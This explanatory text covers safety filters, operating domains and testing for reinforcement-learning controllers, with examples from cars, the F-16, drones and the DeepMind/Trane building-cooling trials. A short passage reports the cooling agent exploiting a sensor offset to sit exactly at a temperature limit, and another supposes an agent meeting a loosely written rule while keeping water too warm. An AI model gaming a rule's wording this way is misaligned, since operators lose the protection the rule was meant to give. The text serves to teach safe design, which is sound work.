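At 20 m/s with a gap of 50 m, $h$ is 10. With $\alpha = 1$ per second, the car must already brake at 2.5 m/s² or more. With $\alpha = 2$ it may coast, and with $\alpha = 2.8$ it may accelerate at the full 2 m/s². All three settings would be safe if the controller could adjust continuously. With half-second decisions, $\alpha = 2.8$ leads to a crash, so the designer has to account for the time between decisions here too.

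Finding $h$ is the hard part. The function $d - v^2/(2b)$ works because full braking always satisfies the condition. The gap $d$ alone doesn't work because its rate of change, $-v$, doesn't contain the acceleration, so the condition wouldn't constrain how the car accelerates or brakes. For complicated systems with limited controls, a formula for $h$ may not be available. Krasowski and colleagues note that moving obstacles make finding one even harder, and that the time to construct a barrier function can grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

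### Checking for an escape at every step

A filter can avoid computing the whole safe set by checking whether there is an escape from the state it is in. A predictive safety filter searches for a sequence of $L$ actions that starts as close as possible to the agent's choice, respects every limit on the way, and ends in a set $M$ where the system can stay safely forever:

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{L-1}} \lVert a_0 - a_{\text{agent}} \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_{k+1} = g(s_k,a_k),\quad s_k \text{ within the limits},\quad s_L \in M$$

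The model $g$ predicts the next state. The filter carries out only $a_0$ and then searches again. If that search finds no solution, the filter continues with the rest of the previous plan, which still ends in $M$.

For the car, $M$ could be standing still in front of the obstacle. Stopping from 20 m/s takes 4 seconds, or eight periods, so a plan that coasts for one period first needs nine. A filter that plans only eight periods ahead would force the car to brake at once, even with a kilometre of clear road. A short horizon makes this filter too cautious but not unsafe. The ten-step shield in Pac-Man did not restrict where its plans ended, so the ghosts could surround the player just beyond its horizon.

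Predictive filters have to solve an optimization problem at every step. To handle disturbances, they must find a plan that works for all those within the assumed bounds. Krasowski and colleagues report that this often restricts the filters to linear models for high-speed systems. Moving obstacles are also a problem, because a place that is safe to stop in now may not be safe when a lorry arrives.

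Engineers can avoid most of the computation by choosing the escape maneuver in advance. Runtime assurance does this with a trusted backup controller, a monitor and a switch. The monitor predicts the path the system will follow if the agent acts for one more period and the backup then takes over. If that path stays within the limits and ends in a state known to be safe, the agent keeps control. Otherwise, the switch hands control to the backup. The version that hands over control completely is called the Simplex architecture. The car table shows the monitor's calculation with full braking as the backup.

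The F-16 fighter has a system of this kind to prevent crashes into the ground. Hobbs and colleagues describe how it saved a student pilot who passed out in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

In that case the main controller was a person, but the method works the same way with a neural network. The safety argument covers the monitor, the switch and the backup, so engineers can retrain the agent without repeating the proof. But the safe set can only be as large as the backup allows. If the car's backup braked at just 3 m/s², it would need almost 67 m to stop from 20 m/s, and the filter would intervene much earlier.

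Designers also have to decide when the agent gets control back, although some backups can't be reversed. Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, studied a six-rotor drone whose backup cuts the motors and opens a parachute. If the monitor triggers the backup too early, it ends flights that were going well, and if it waits too long, the drone leaves its permitted area. They trained the switch by reinforcement learning, with penalties for leaving the area and for opening the parachute, and it did better in their experiments than a hand-designed rule. It gives no hard guarantee, though, because with finite penalties the best policy can still involve some risk of leaving the area.

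*Guardrails*, a newer filter for the F-16, blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup manoeuvre. The pilot has full control far from any limit. As the aircraft gets closer to one, the filter gradually gives the backup more weight, until it replaces the pilot's commands completely. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the filter in 14 scenarios over five real flights, with limits on altitude, acceleration and location. The pilot deliberately tried to break the limits, and the filter kept the aircraft within them every time. This is good evidence that such filters can work on a full-sized aircraft, though 14 scenarios can't cover everything a pilot or a learned controller might do.

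### Replacement, projection and masking

A filter must replace any action it finds unsafe. Suppose the car is 52 m from the obstacle and the agent selects an acceleration of 2 m/s². The formula for the gap gives a highest safe acceleration of about 0.93 m/s².

Replacement discards the agent's choice and substitutes another action, which can be a fixed failsafe, such as full braking, or a random pick from the safe actions. Projection selects the safe action nearest to the agent's choice, here 0.93 m/s². Control barrier functions and predictive filters usually use projection.

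Masking limits the available actions before the agent chooses one. Continuous actions can't be removed one by one, so Krasowski and colleagues rescale the agent's full range to fit inside the safe one. Their version requires both ranges to have the same centre. The car's full range is −5 to 2 m/s², which is centred on −1.5, and the largest safe range with that centre is −3.93 to 0.93 m/s². This removes the hardest braking as well as the excess acceleration, and the car may need that braking a moment later.

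A related method, ATACOM, constructs new actions that are all safe by letting a robot move only in directions that keep its constraints satisfied. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021) compares this to a point moving on a sphere, which stays on the surface if its velocity is always tangent to it. In a simulated air-hockey task, the robot still violated its constraints slightly because it moved in discrete steps, but a correction term stopped the violations from accumulating.

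In the pendulum and quadrotor experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, nearly every combination of method and algorithm ended up equally good at balancing the pendulum. The quadrotor, which the agent had to hold steady in a vertical plane, brought out larger differences. It had six state variables, two continuous controls and random disturbances. The researchers trained each combination with ten random seeds. For three common algorithms with continuous actions, PPO, TD3 and SAC, the finished agents scored as follows on the quadrotor, where rewards closer to zero are better and replacement means a random safe action:

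| Algorithm | Reward, no filter | Reward, projection | Reward, replacement | Steps changed by projection | Steps changed by replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | −0.86 | −0.31 | −0.39 | 47% | 23% |
| TD3 | −0.90 | −0.25 | −0.19 | 26% | 12% |
| SAC | −0.88 | −0.20 | −0.15 | 52% | 5% |

Without a filter, these agents had violation rates of 94% to 96%. Each filter reduced the rate to zero, which confirms that the filters worked as designed. But the disturbances came from the same bounded range used to compute the safe set, so the experiment didn't test disturbances outside that range.

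Replacement ranked first on average, but the results differed greatly between algorithms. Masking was the best of the three methods with TD3, at −0.16, and the worst with PPO, at −0.43. A version of PPO that chose from a short list of discrete actions scored −0.11 without a filter, and its agents committed almost no violations once trained. Guaranteeing safety during training would still have required a filter.

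The car example shows why projection has to intervene so often. If the filter reduces the car's acceleration to 0.93 m/s² at 52 m, the car ends the period exactly on the edge of the safe set, where the only safe action is full braking. If the agent chooses any other action, the filter intervenes again. On the edge, a tiny rounding error can also leave the optimization problem with no solution. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a failsafe action ready, and advise against projection unless the designers already have a barrier function or a predictive filter.

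### A safety layer learned from data

All these filters need equations of motion. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, tried learning the necessary part from data. Their safety layer sits after the policy network and watches measurable quantities that must stay below a limit, such as a temperature. For each quantity $c$, a small neural network $g$ estimates how strongly the action affects it over one step:

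$$c(s') \approx c(s) + g(s)^{\top} a$$

Because the prediction is linear in the action, the layer can calculate the nearest action that keeps $c$ at or below its limit $C$ directly:

$$a^{*} = a - \lambda\, g(s), \qquad \lambda = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{c(s) + g(s)^{\top}a - C}{g(s)^{\top}g(s)}\right)$$

Suppose a ball is at position 0.85, must not go above 0.9, and moves 0.1 per step for each unit of speed. The agent chooses speed 1, which would take the ball to 0.95. The formula gives $\lambda = 0.05/0.01 = 5$ and a corrected speed of $1 - 5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$, which takes the ball exactly to 0.9. The formula assumes that only one limit matters at a time, so a ball heading into a corner may need a different method.

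Dalal and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. They tested the layer on four simulated tasks, two with a ball and two with a spaceship between walls. In ten training runs per task, the agent never crossed a boundary. When they instead penalized the agent for approaching the walls, it still crossed boundaries at all six penalty distances they tried. In the spaceship tasks, only the agent with the safety layer learned to reach the target, since the others kept hitting walls and having to start again.

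This was an impressive result for such a simple method, but it gives weaker assurance than a proof. Training makes the model's error small on average over the data, but a filter needs a bound on the worst-case error. For example, when the researchers repeated one random action throughout each training episode, the model's predictions became more accurate but the safety layer performed worse. Larger learned models of the world have the same weakness. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) points out that a wrong prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable.

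Looking only one step ahead causes a separate problem, even with a perfect model. If the layer monitored only the car's gap, it would let the car coast at 20 m/s until the obstacle was 10 m away, although the car needs 40 m to stop. Dalal and colleagues dealt with inertia by making the layer intervene a little before the real boundary. In the spaceship corridor, a margin of one twentieth of the width was enough. The car would need a margin of 40 m at 20 m/s and 160 m at 40 m/s, and whoever set the margin would have to know the car's braking distance.

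### What a filter costs

A filter has to finish its calculation before the next action is due. It also needs fresh information about the state, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world. When a car is moving at 20 m/s, a position reading that is 0.1 seconds old is off by 2 m. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability does most of the computation beforehand, so the filter can look up the answer quickly, but a change to the car or its surroundings may mean computing everything again. Predictive filters and simulated backups calculate as they go, so they adapt more easily.

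Limits can also conflict. With $\alpha = 1$, the barrier function requires the car to brake at 2.5 m/s² or more at 50 m. Suppose another rule forbids braking harder than 2 m/s², to protect the car behind. No action then satisfies both rules. The designer has to compute a safe set for the two rules together, which in this case means starting to brake 100 m from the obstacle. If the conflict is discovered only while the car is driving, the filter needs a fallback, and someone must already have decided which rule takes priority.

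The filter's safety also depends on how accurate the numbers in its model are. It lets the car coast at 50 m because its model sets braking at 5 m/s². If worn brakes manage only 4 m/s², the car hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s. It hits at about 6 m/s if the brakes reach 5 m/s² but take 0.2 seconds to respond, and it would hit much faster on ice.

A designer can allow for worn brakes and a delay by assuming that the car brakes at 4 m/s² after a 0.2-second delay. The car then needs 64 m to coast safely for one more period, instead of 50 m, so a car with good brakes has to slow down 14 m earlier than necessary every time. In dense traffic, other drivers may keep moving into the gap, and the filter will brake again.

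## How are the bounds of a real system chosen and written down?

The distance at which a car's filter starts to brake depends on assumptions that the filter can't check, such as the condition of the brakes. Someone has to decide how much brake wear to allow for, whether the car may drive on ice, and which quantities to measure. An industrial system needs dozens of these decisions, and people who know the machine but have never worked with reinforcement learning have to make many of them.

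The cooling of large buildings is a well-documented example. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind and Google, working with the building-management company Trane Technologies, let an agent run the cooling at a university campus and at a commercial complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. At each site, a chiller plant makes cold water, which circulates through the buildings and carries heat away. Hand-written rules, known as the Sequence of Operations, normally decide which machines run and set targets, called setpoints, such as the temperature of the water leaving each chiller. The agent chose these setpoints instead, every five minutes. Its reward was the negative of the energy used, so without limits it would have earned the most reward by switching the plant off.

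### From a hazard to a rule that software can check

Engineers usually start with a list of hazards, meaning the kinds of harm the system could cause. For a chiller plant, these might include people falling ill in overheated rooms and chillers wearing out because they start too often. Software can't check for either directly, so engineers next look for something related to each that they can measure. The temperature of the water the plant supplies can stand in for room temperature, and a record of when each chiller starts and stops for wear.

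Each quantity then needs a range. At one site, the agent could set each chiller's water temperature between 40 and 52°F (about 4 to 11°C) and run one to three cooling towers. A range alone would let the agent swing a chiller from 40 to 52°F and back every ten minutes, so the software also limited how much each continuous setpoint could change at once.

Other rules concern the order and timing of events. Engineers can write these in temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli brought into computer science in 1977. It adds symbols for "always" (□) and "eventually" (◇) to the usual ones for "if … then" (→) and "not" (¬). A subscript limits a symbol to a period of time, so ◇ with the subscript [0, 5 s] means "at some point in the next five seconds". The first two rules below are translated from the cooling project, and the third might apply to a delivery drone.

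| Rule in words | Rule in symbols |
|---|---|
| The supply water never gets warmer than 45°F | $\Box\,(T \le 45)$ |
| A chiller that switches on or off doesn't switch again for two hours | $\Box\,(\text{switch} \to \Box_{(0,\,2\,\text{h})}\,\neg\,\text{switch})$ |
| If the drone loses contact, it starts to land within five seconds | $\Box\,(\text{lost} \to \Diamond_{[0,\,5\,\text{s}]}\,\text{landing})$ |

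Software can test a recording or a prediction against rules like these. The first rule holds over a fixed period exactly when the highest temperature in that period is at most 45°F, which is the form Luo and colleagues used. A shield that enforces the second rule would need a timer in the state, as with the valve on the hot-water tank. With decisions every five minutes, each timer has 24 values, so timers for three chillers would multiply the number of states by $24^3 = 13{,}824$.

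A rule can be precise and still not mean what its author intended. Suppose a facility manager finds the 45°F limit too strict and agrees that the water may get warmer as long as it is back at 45°F within 15 minutes:

$$\Box\,(T > 45 \to \Diamond_{[0,\,15\,\text{min}]}\; T \le 45)$$

A plant whose five-minute readings repeat the sequence 50, 50, 50, 45 satisfies this rule, although three quarters of its readings are too warm. A human operator would probably never run the plant that way, but an agent might well do so if it saved energy.

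The designers also have to decide what to leave out. They can safely drop a feature that makes no difference to which actions are safe, like the dots in Pac-Man. If a feature does make a difference, they can still drop it, but then they should allow only the actions that are safe for every value it could have. A car that can't detect wet roads, for example, would have to brake as if every road were wet.

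Luo and colleagues kept 50 of the 176 available measurements, mainly because their neural networks, which had to predict the effects of each possible action, often relied on the measurements alone. The old rules had chosen nearly the same actions throughout the historical data, so the networks could predict well without learning what a different action would do. Such a network is useless for safety checks because it predicts the same temperature for every action. The team used expert knowledge and statistical importance scores to cut the inputs, which forced the networks to use the action. This was sensible, but importance scores come from the data, so they can easily undervalue a measurement that matters only in a rare fault.

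### The limits on the cooling agent

The final list had 59 limits on actions and 24 on observations, such as the temperature of the supply water. The team made all the action limits absolute, because the agent can always obey a limit on its own actions. Nobody could guarantee the observation limits, because values like the water temperature also depend on the weather and on how many people are in the building. The operators tolerated small violations of these limits.

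DeepMind's engineers drew up the list of limits with Trane and the facility managers, and stored it in each site's configuration file along with the sensors, the available actions and the objective. Some limits were simple inequalities. Another limit capped one temperature using a nested formula of six other quantities, some measured and some chosen by the facility manager.

Every five minutes, the software generated up to 100,000 combinations of setpoints that met the action limits. For each one, ten neural networks predicted the energy use and the highest or lowest value of every limited reading over the next 15 minutes. The software then calculated the average prediction $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$, which is large when the networks disagree. It kept a combination only if, for every upper limit $u$,

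$$\mu + \sigma \le u$$

If the networks predicted a peak water temperature of 44.6°F on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the software rejected the combination because the sum, 45.1°F, was over the limit, even though the average was under it. From the remaining combinations, the agent usually chose one with low predicted energy use. In 5% of decisions it explored, favouring combinations that had passed the same checks and looked promising but uncertain. As with the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues, the checks on observations work only if the learned predictions are right.

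Looking 15 minutes ahead was not enough for the two-hour rule, because the agent would have needed to know that the other chillers could handle the load for the next two hours before switching one off. The team therefore wrote separate rules for how many chillers to run and let the agent control the other setpoints. They also considered letting it change the order in which chillers start, but left this out of the action set because the effects last for weeks.

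The building-management system ran its own safety checks on the agent's setpoints and could change them before they reached the machines. By default, the plant followed its ordinary rules, the Sequence of Operations, and the agent could take over only after an operator flipped a switch. Control returned automatically to those rules if the agent broke a limit by more than a set tolerance, or if no combination of setpoints passed the checks. Staff on either side could also take control away from the agent whenever they were uncomfortable with its choices, and Trane then had to switch the agent back on by hand.

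To measure the savings, the team alternated daily between the agent and the ordinary rules for three months at each site. They discarded the first two hours after each switch and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The agent used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the commercial complex. The team had tuned the ordinary rules beforehand, so the savings relative to a typical plant might be larger. The agent saved less in hot weather with a heavy load, when the machines run near full capacity and it has fewer options. It stayed within the observation limits most of the time, about as often as the ordinary rules did.

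*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts these two trials as its case for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling, but notes that they were field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout. Luo and colleagues based their algorithm on the one that cools Google's data centres, which Gamble and Gao of Google and DeepMind described in 2018. The survey doesn't count the data centres as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning without a public first-hand source showing that the controller wasn't an ordinary predictive one. That distinction is partly a question of definition, because the agent in the two buildings also predicted the results of many possible actions and picked a good one, and Luo and colleagues call the two algorithms similar.

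### Writing down the conditions

Besides setting limits on setpoints and temperatures, engineers write an operational design domain (ODD), which defines when the agent may run at all. The idea comes from the car industry, as Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) point out in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*. Road standards such as SAE J3016 use the term for the conditions in which an automated driving system is meant to work. An ODD for a robotaxi might cover city streets in daylight, at up to 50 km/h and without snow. The British specification PAS 1883 and the international standard ISO 34503 provide a hierarchy of such conditions, so that different companies describe them in the same way.

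"ODD" has a narrower meaning in aviation than it does for cars. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls the conditions for the whole system the operational domain and uses "ODD" only for the conditions of the learned part. The learned part needs a more detailed description because its ODD determines which training data the developers must collect and which data they should watch for in operation.

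Kaakai and colleagues show how one becomes the other with an aircraft's flight envelope, the combinations of altitude and speed at which it can fly safely. They give speed as a Mach number, the ratio of airspeed to the speed of sound. In their example, a learned model helps only during takeoff:

| Part of the system | Mach number | Altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Component that contains the learned model | 0 to 0.4 | −1,300 to 15,000 ft |
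| Learned model itself | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 15,000 ft |

The model has a smaller domain than the component that contains it because there is too little data on takeoffs below sea level to learn from. The component has to recognize those takeoffs and handle them without the model.

Besides altitude and speed, Kaakai and colleagues list environmental parameters, such as temperature, wind, ice and dust, and the health of the system itself. An ODD may cover only a fully working aircraft, or it may also cover one with a failed sensor or a damaged control surface. Where relevant, it should also record how often each value occurs, because a developer can't tell from a range of −20 to 40°C whether to expect 40°C every afternoon or once a decade.

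EASA sets objectives for all this but doesn't prescribe a method. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center propose one in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*. The developers first describe who will use the system and how, including scenarios outside its intended conditions. They then write the operational domain as a table, divide the system's functions among its parts, derive the ODD of the learned part, and use that ODD to choose the model's inputs. Each parameter in the ODD should be traceable to its counterpart in the whole system's operational domain, if it has one. Werner and colleagues tried this on a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress large tables of advice for pilots. The resulting ODD was more detailed than earlier ones for the same task, though a detailed ODD can still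 omit something.

### Combinations nobody examined

Setting a separate range for each variable produces a box that includes every combination of their values. The two takeoff ranges form a rectangle, and one of its corners represents an aircraft standing still at 15,000 feet, where no airport has a runway. Kaakai and colleagues therefore draw the domain as an irregular pentagon that excludes this corner.

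That corner is harmless because no aircraft will take off there, but other corners can be both possible and dangerous. Suppose tests show that a delivery drone can fly empty in a 10 m/s wind and can carry a 2 kg package in still air. An ODD that allows winds up to 10 m/s and packages up to 2 kg also includes carrying a 2 kg package in a 10 m/s wind, which nobody has tested.

EASA's guidance deals with this by letting the range of one parameter depend on the value of another. If further tests supported it, the drone's designers could add a joint limit on the wind speed $w$ in m/s and the package mass $m$ in kg:

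$$w + 3m \le 12$$

Both original test conditions meet this limit, but the untried corner, where the sum is $10 + 6 = 16$, does not. The limit removes about 13% of the box.

As parameters are added, the box soon has too many corners to test in practice. A box with $n$ parameters has $2^n$ corners, so the cooling agent's 12 setpoints give 4,096. An engineer who tests each setpoint at its lowest and highest value, with the others at normal levels, runs 24 tests and never tests a corner. Luo and colleagues estimated that even a coarse list of settings contained about ten million combinations before they applied the action limits. With the limits, the software typically generated about 100,000. The limits therefore excluded most combinations, even though every setpoint in them was within its own range.

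A box can also omit a relevant parameter. Kaakai and colleagues give the example of a takeoff domain that leaves out air temperature. If the aircraft takes off in warmer air than the training data covered, its altitude and speed are still within range, so the takeoff looks normal, but the model responds as if the aircraft were flying at a different speed. Monitoring the listed parameters in flight won't reliably reveal this, because temperature isn't one of them.

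Even a complete list applies to readings, not directly to the world. Kaakai and colleagues describe a scaling error that turns 20,000 feet into 2,000, which makes a forbidden altitude appear to be in the middle of the takeoff domain. Luo and colleagues found sensors at the cooling sites that used different units from the limits, and a chiller whose own sensor read 2°F higher than the main supply sensor. The agent learned to set that chiller to 47°F, which brought the main sensor to exactly 45°F, the limit. This was allowed because the limit applied to the main sensor. But if the main sensor had been reading too low, the same behaviour would have made the water too warm without breaking any written rule.

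### Aviation guidance on reinforcement learning

EASA's March 2024 guidance, Issue 02, covers supervised and unsupervised learning but not reinforcement learning, and it assumes that developers freeze the model when they seek approval. The cooling agent learned by reinforcement and its developers retrained it daily, so a similar agent on an aircraft would be outside the guidance for both reasons. However, the chapter on defining the operational domain applies to every kind of learning. A company that trains a flight controller by reinforcement learning can therefore use Issue 02 to describe the whole system's operating conditions, but gets no dedicated guidance on developing and checking the learned part.

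In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. They leave reinforcement learning to a future extension, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft Issue 03 that covers reinforcement learning and systems that operate with a remote human supervisor or none. Developers can work from this draft, but it could still change. Comments closed on 12 August, and in a paper for a conference that September, EASA (2026) still called Issue 03 a proposal and listed reinforcement learning among emerging technologies.

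### Who decides, and who widens the limits

EASA expects the applicant, usually the company seeking approval, to define the domain. This makes sense because the company knows its system best. But every extra parameter means more data to collect and more tests to run, so the company also has a reason to keep the list of parameters short. A regulator can easily question a listed range, but will notice that a parameter such as air temperature is missing only if they already suspect that it matters.

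The facility managers at the cooling sites could easily judge whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never needed to list every unacceptable situation in advance. The limits in the first lists sometimes contradicted each other and left the agent with no allowed setpoints. Engineers also sometimes noticed the Sequence of Operations taking actions that the limits denied to the agent, so they worked with Trane to find and relax those limits.

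Many of these changes were probably right, since some limits were so tight that the ordinary rules broke them too. But this way of finding errors mostly catches limits that are too strict. If a limit blocks something useful, the agent gets stuck or saves less energy, and someone investigates. A limit that is too loose may cause no trouble for years, and may even make the agent appear to perform better.

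A good record also tempts people to widen the agent's limits. With daily alternation over three months, an agent is in control for about 45 days. If it has no serious failures in that time, people will reasonably trust it more, but an agent that has one every 15 days on average has a 5% chance of having none in 45 days. The record also comes entirely from inside the old limits, so it is weak evidence of what the agent would do beyond them.

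Sometimes the limits are too narrow. Kaakai and colleagues note that heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff, which the domain in their example doesn't allow. The manufacturer could exclude those aircraft or raise the limit to 0.5. Changing the document is easy, but the learned model was not trained on takeoffs between Mach 0.4 and 0.5. The manufacturer would have to collect data for those speeds, retrain the model and test it there before using it to assist a cargo takeoff.

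## How is an agent tested inside its bounds?

Raising a takeoff limit from Mach 0.4 to 0.5 gives engineers a new region to test. The region has fixed edges, but it usually contains too many states to test them all. If 20 variables describe a system and each has 10 levels, the system has $10^{20}$ states. A computer that checks a million states a second would need $10^{14}$ seconds, or about three million years, to check them. A computer a million times faster would finish in about three years, but six more variables would bring the time back to three million years. The cooling agent used 50 measurements, 30 more than the number of variables in this example.

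Testers therefore need methods that don't visit every state. They can prove a statement about a whole region of states at once, run random trials and calculate how often failures could still occur, or deliberately search for failures. Even an agent with a shield needs testing, because a shield enforces only the rules its designers gave it. A shielded drone could avoid every building and still circle until its battery runs out. Many other agents have no shield at all, because nobody has the model needed to compute one.

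### Proving a property for every input

A neural-network verifier is a program that takes a trained network, a region of inputs and a claim about the outputs. It tries to prove the claim for every input in the region or to find a counterexample, an input that makes the claim false. If it can do neither in the time allowed, the claim remains unresolved.

Take a tiny network that decides how hard a drone should correct its course. The input $x$ is the drone's distance to one side of its route, between −1 and 1, and the output is

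$$y = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$$

Each of the two terms is a node of the network. The function $\max(0,\cdot)$, called a ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The claim is that $y$ never exceeds 1.5.

One way to prove this is to split the problem into cases. If $x$ is positive, the second node outputs zero and $y = x$. If $x$ is negative, the first node outputs zero and $y = -x$. In each case the network is linear and its highest value is 1. This always works in principle, but a network with $n$ nodes can have up to $2^n$ cases.

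Another way is to bound the output without splitting. Each node's output is between 0 and 1, so $y$ is at most 2. This bound is too loose to prove the claim, because it allows for both nodes reaching 1 together, which can't happen. Straight lines give a tighter bound. Between −1 and 1, $\max(0,x)$ is never above $(1+x)/2$, and $\max(0,-x)$ is never above $(1-x)/2$. Adding the two lines cancels $x$ and leaves $y \le 1$, which proves the claim.

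Larger networks usually need both methods. The verifier calculates a bound, and if the bound is too loose, it splits the region or one of the nodes into two cases and bounds each case separately.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) made this practical for a real control task. They studied 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five numbers that describe the aircraft and a nearby intruder, and recommends one of five actions, such as turning or staying on course. Each network has 300 ReLU nodes, so splitting on all of them would give $2^{300}$ cases, or about $10^{90}$. Earlier tools could handle only 10 to 20 nodes in a single layer.

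Reluplex searches for a counterexample, at first allowing nodes to violate the ReLU rule. It then corrects the violations one at a time and splits a node into two cases only when the corrections fail, so many nodes never need splitting. Katz and colleagues used it to prove that the network's advice is never "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close enough and on a collision course.

Some of these early proofs took days, and some never finished. Verifiers have improved greatly since then, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Three of the 13 tools solved all 186 standard checks on the ACAS Xu networks, each within the limit of 116 seconds. They proved 139 claims and found counterexamples to the other 47.

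The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Its results on four of the benchmarks show what makes a problem hard:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs covered by each check | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ranges of five flight variables | 186 of 186 |
| Control systems with a learned safe set | 1,000 to 4,000 | All states, described by two to six variables | 12 of 12 |
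| Large image classifier | 138 million | Small changes to one image | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Small changes to one image | 123 of 200 |

The large image classifier has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, but each of the 18 proofs covers only images that are nearly identical to a chosen one. The vision transformers are far smaller, but they use functions that are more complicated than ReLUs and harder to bound.

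The control-system checks come closest to what a reinforcement-learning agent needs. Each network in this benchmark combines a controller, the system's equations of motion and a learned function that marks the safe set. The verifier has to show that the safe set contains no unsafe state and that the controller keeps the system inside it. Each control task has two networks, and the researchers trained one of them further. Six of the 12 networks passed, and the tools found counterexamples for the other six. This result is strong because it covers the whole state space, but so far only for systems with a handful of variables.

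The ACAS Xu proofs cover one piece of advice at a time. They don't show that two aircraft will miss each other, because that depends on how both fly afterwards. To prove they will miss, engineers have to include a model of the aircraft, and the proof then depends on that model too.

Verifiers can also contain bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to back up a counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one, on a benchmark designed to expose such errors. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code, gave none and came second, solving 3,108 problems. Because of rounding, a network output extremely close to a limit may cross it on one computer but not on another.

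### Counting trials without a failure

Random trials need no access to the network and no equations. Suppose an agent fails with probability $p$ on each flight and the flights are independent. The chance that it completes $n$ flights without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To get a 95% upper limit on $p$, testers find the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

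The last step uses the approximation $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$, which holds when $p$ is small. After 1,000 flights without a crash, the upper limit on the crash rate is therefore 0.3% per flight. The real rate could be much lower, or zero, but if it were above 0.3%, the chance of 1,000 flights without a crash would be less than 5%.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would need

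$$\frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. If one person died along the way, the distance needed would rise to about 435 million miles. Injuries are more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to match the human rate. But a car that rarely causes minor injuries could still have a rare fault that kills people.

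The rule doesn't depend on the number of states, so three million trials without a failure give an upper limit of one in a million on the failure rate, whether the system has a thousand states or $10^{20}$. This makes random testing practical for systems too large to check exhaustively. However, if the trials sample all $10^{20}$ states evenly, one in a million of them is still $10^{14}$ states in which the agent might fail. That may be acceptable if the agent meets those states as rarely in use as in testing, but it is much less reassuring if something steers the agent towards them.

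The trials also have to resemble real use and be independent of each other. A thousand flights on one calm afternoon are hardly better than one flight as a test of how the drone handles weather. And the agent has to stay the same throughout the trials. The cooling agent's developers retrained it every day, so strictly speaking each version had a record of one day at most. Simulation makes it easy to repeat the trials after retraining, but the limit of $3/n$ then applies to failures in the simulator.

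### Searching for failures

Random trials mostly cover ordinary situations. Suppose a drone crashes only if the wind displaces it four times in a row, with a 5% chance each time. It would crash in $0.05^4$ of runs, or one in 160,000. Testers would need about 480,000 random runs for a 95% chance of seeing a crash.

Adaptive stress testing finds such failures faster by letting a search algorithm control the chance events in a simulator. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to test an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The algorithm chooses the gusts, sensor errors and movements of other aircraft, and it earns a reward for making the agent fail, while the agent itself stays unchanged. The search can use reinforcement learning, with the agent under test treated as part of the environment.

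If failure were all that counted, the algorithm could simply create a hurricane. It therefore also loses reward for choosing unlikely events. If $w_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$, it looks for

$$\max_{w_1,\dots,w_T} \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(w_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_T \text{ being a failure}$$

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure gets the highest score. If a run doesn't end in failure, the algorithm gets a penalty that grows with the agent's distance from failure. When the first gust pushes the drone closer to a wall, the penalty shrinks, and the algorithm learns to try a second gust. The result is a specific scenario that engineers can replay and study.

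When a shield's designers compute its safe set, they also treat the wind as an opponent, but they consider every move it could make, while adaptive stress testing tries only some. If adaptive stress testing finds no failure, there may be none, or the search may have missed one. For example, the algorithm may keep steering the drone towards a wall that it always just misses, and never try the other side of the map, where the drone would crash. The $3/n$ rule doesn't apply here either, because the runs weren't random.

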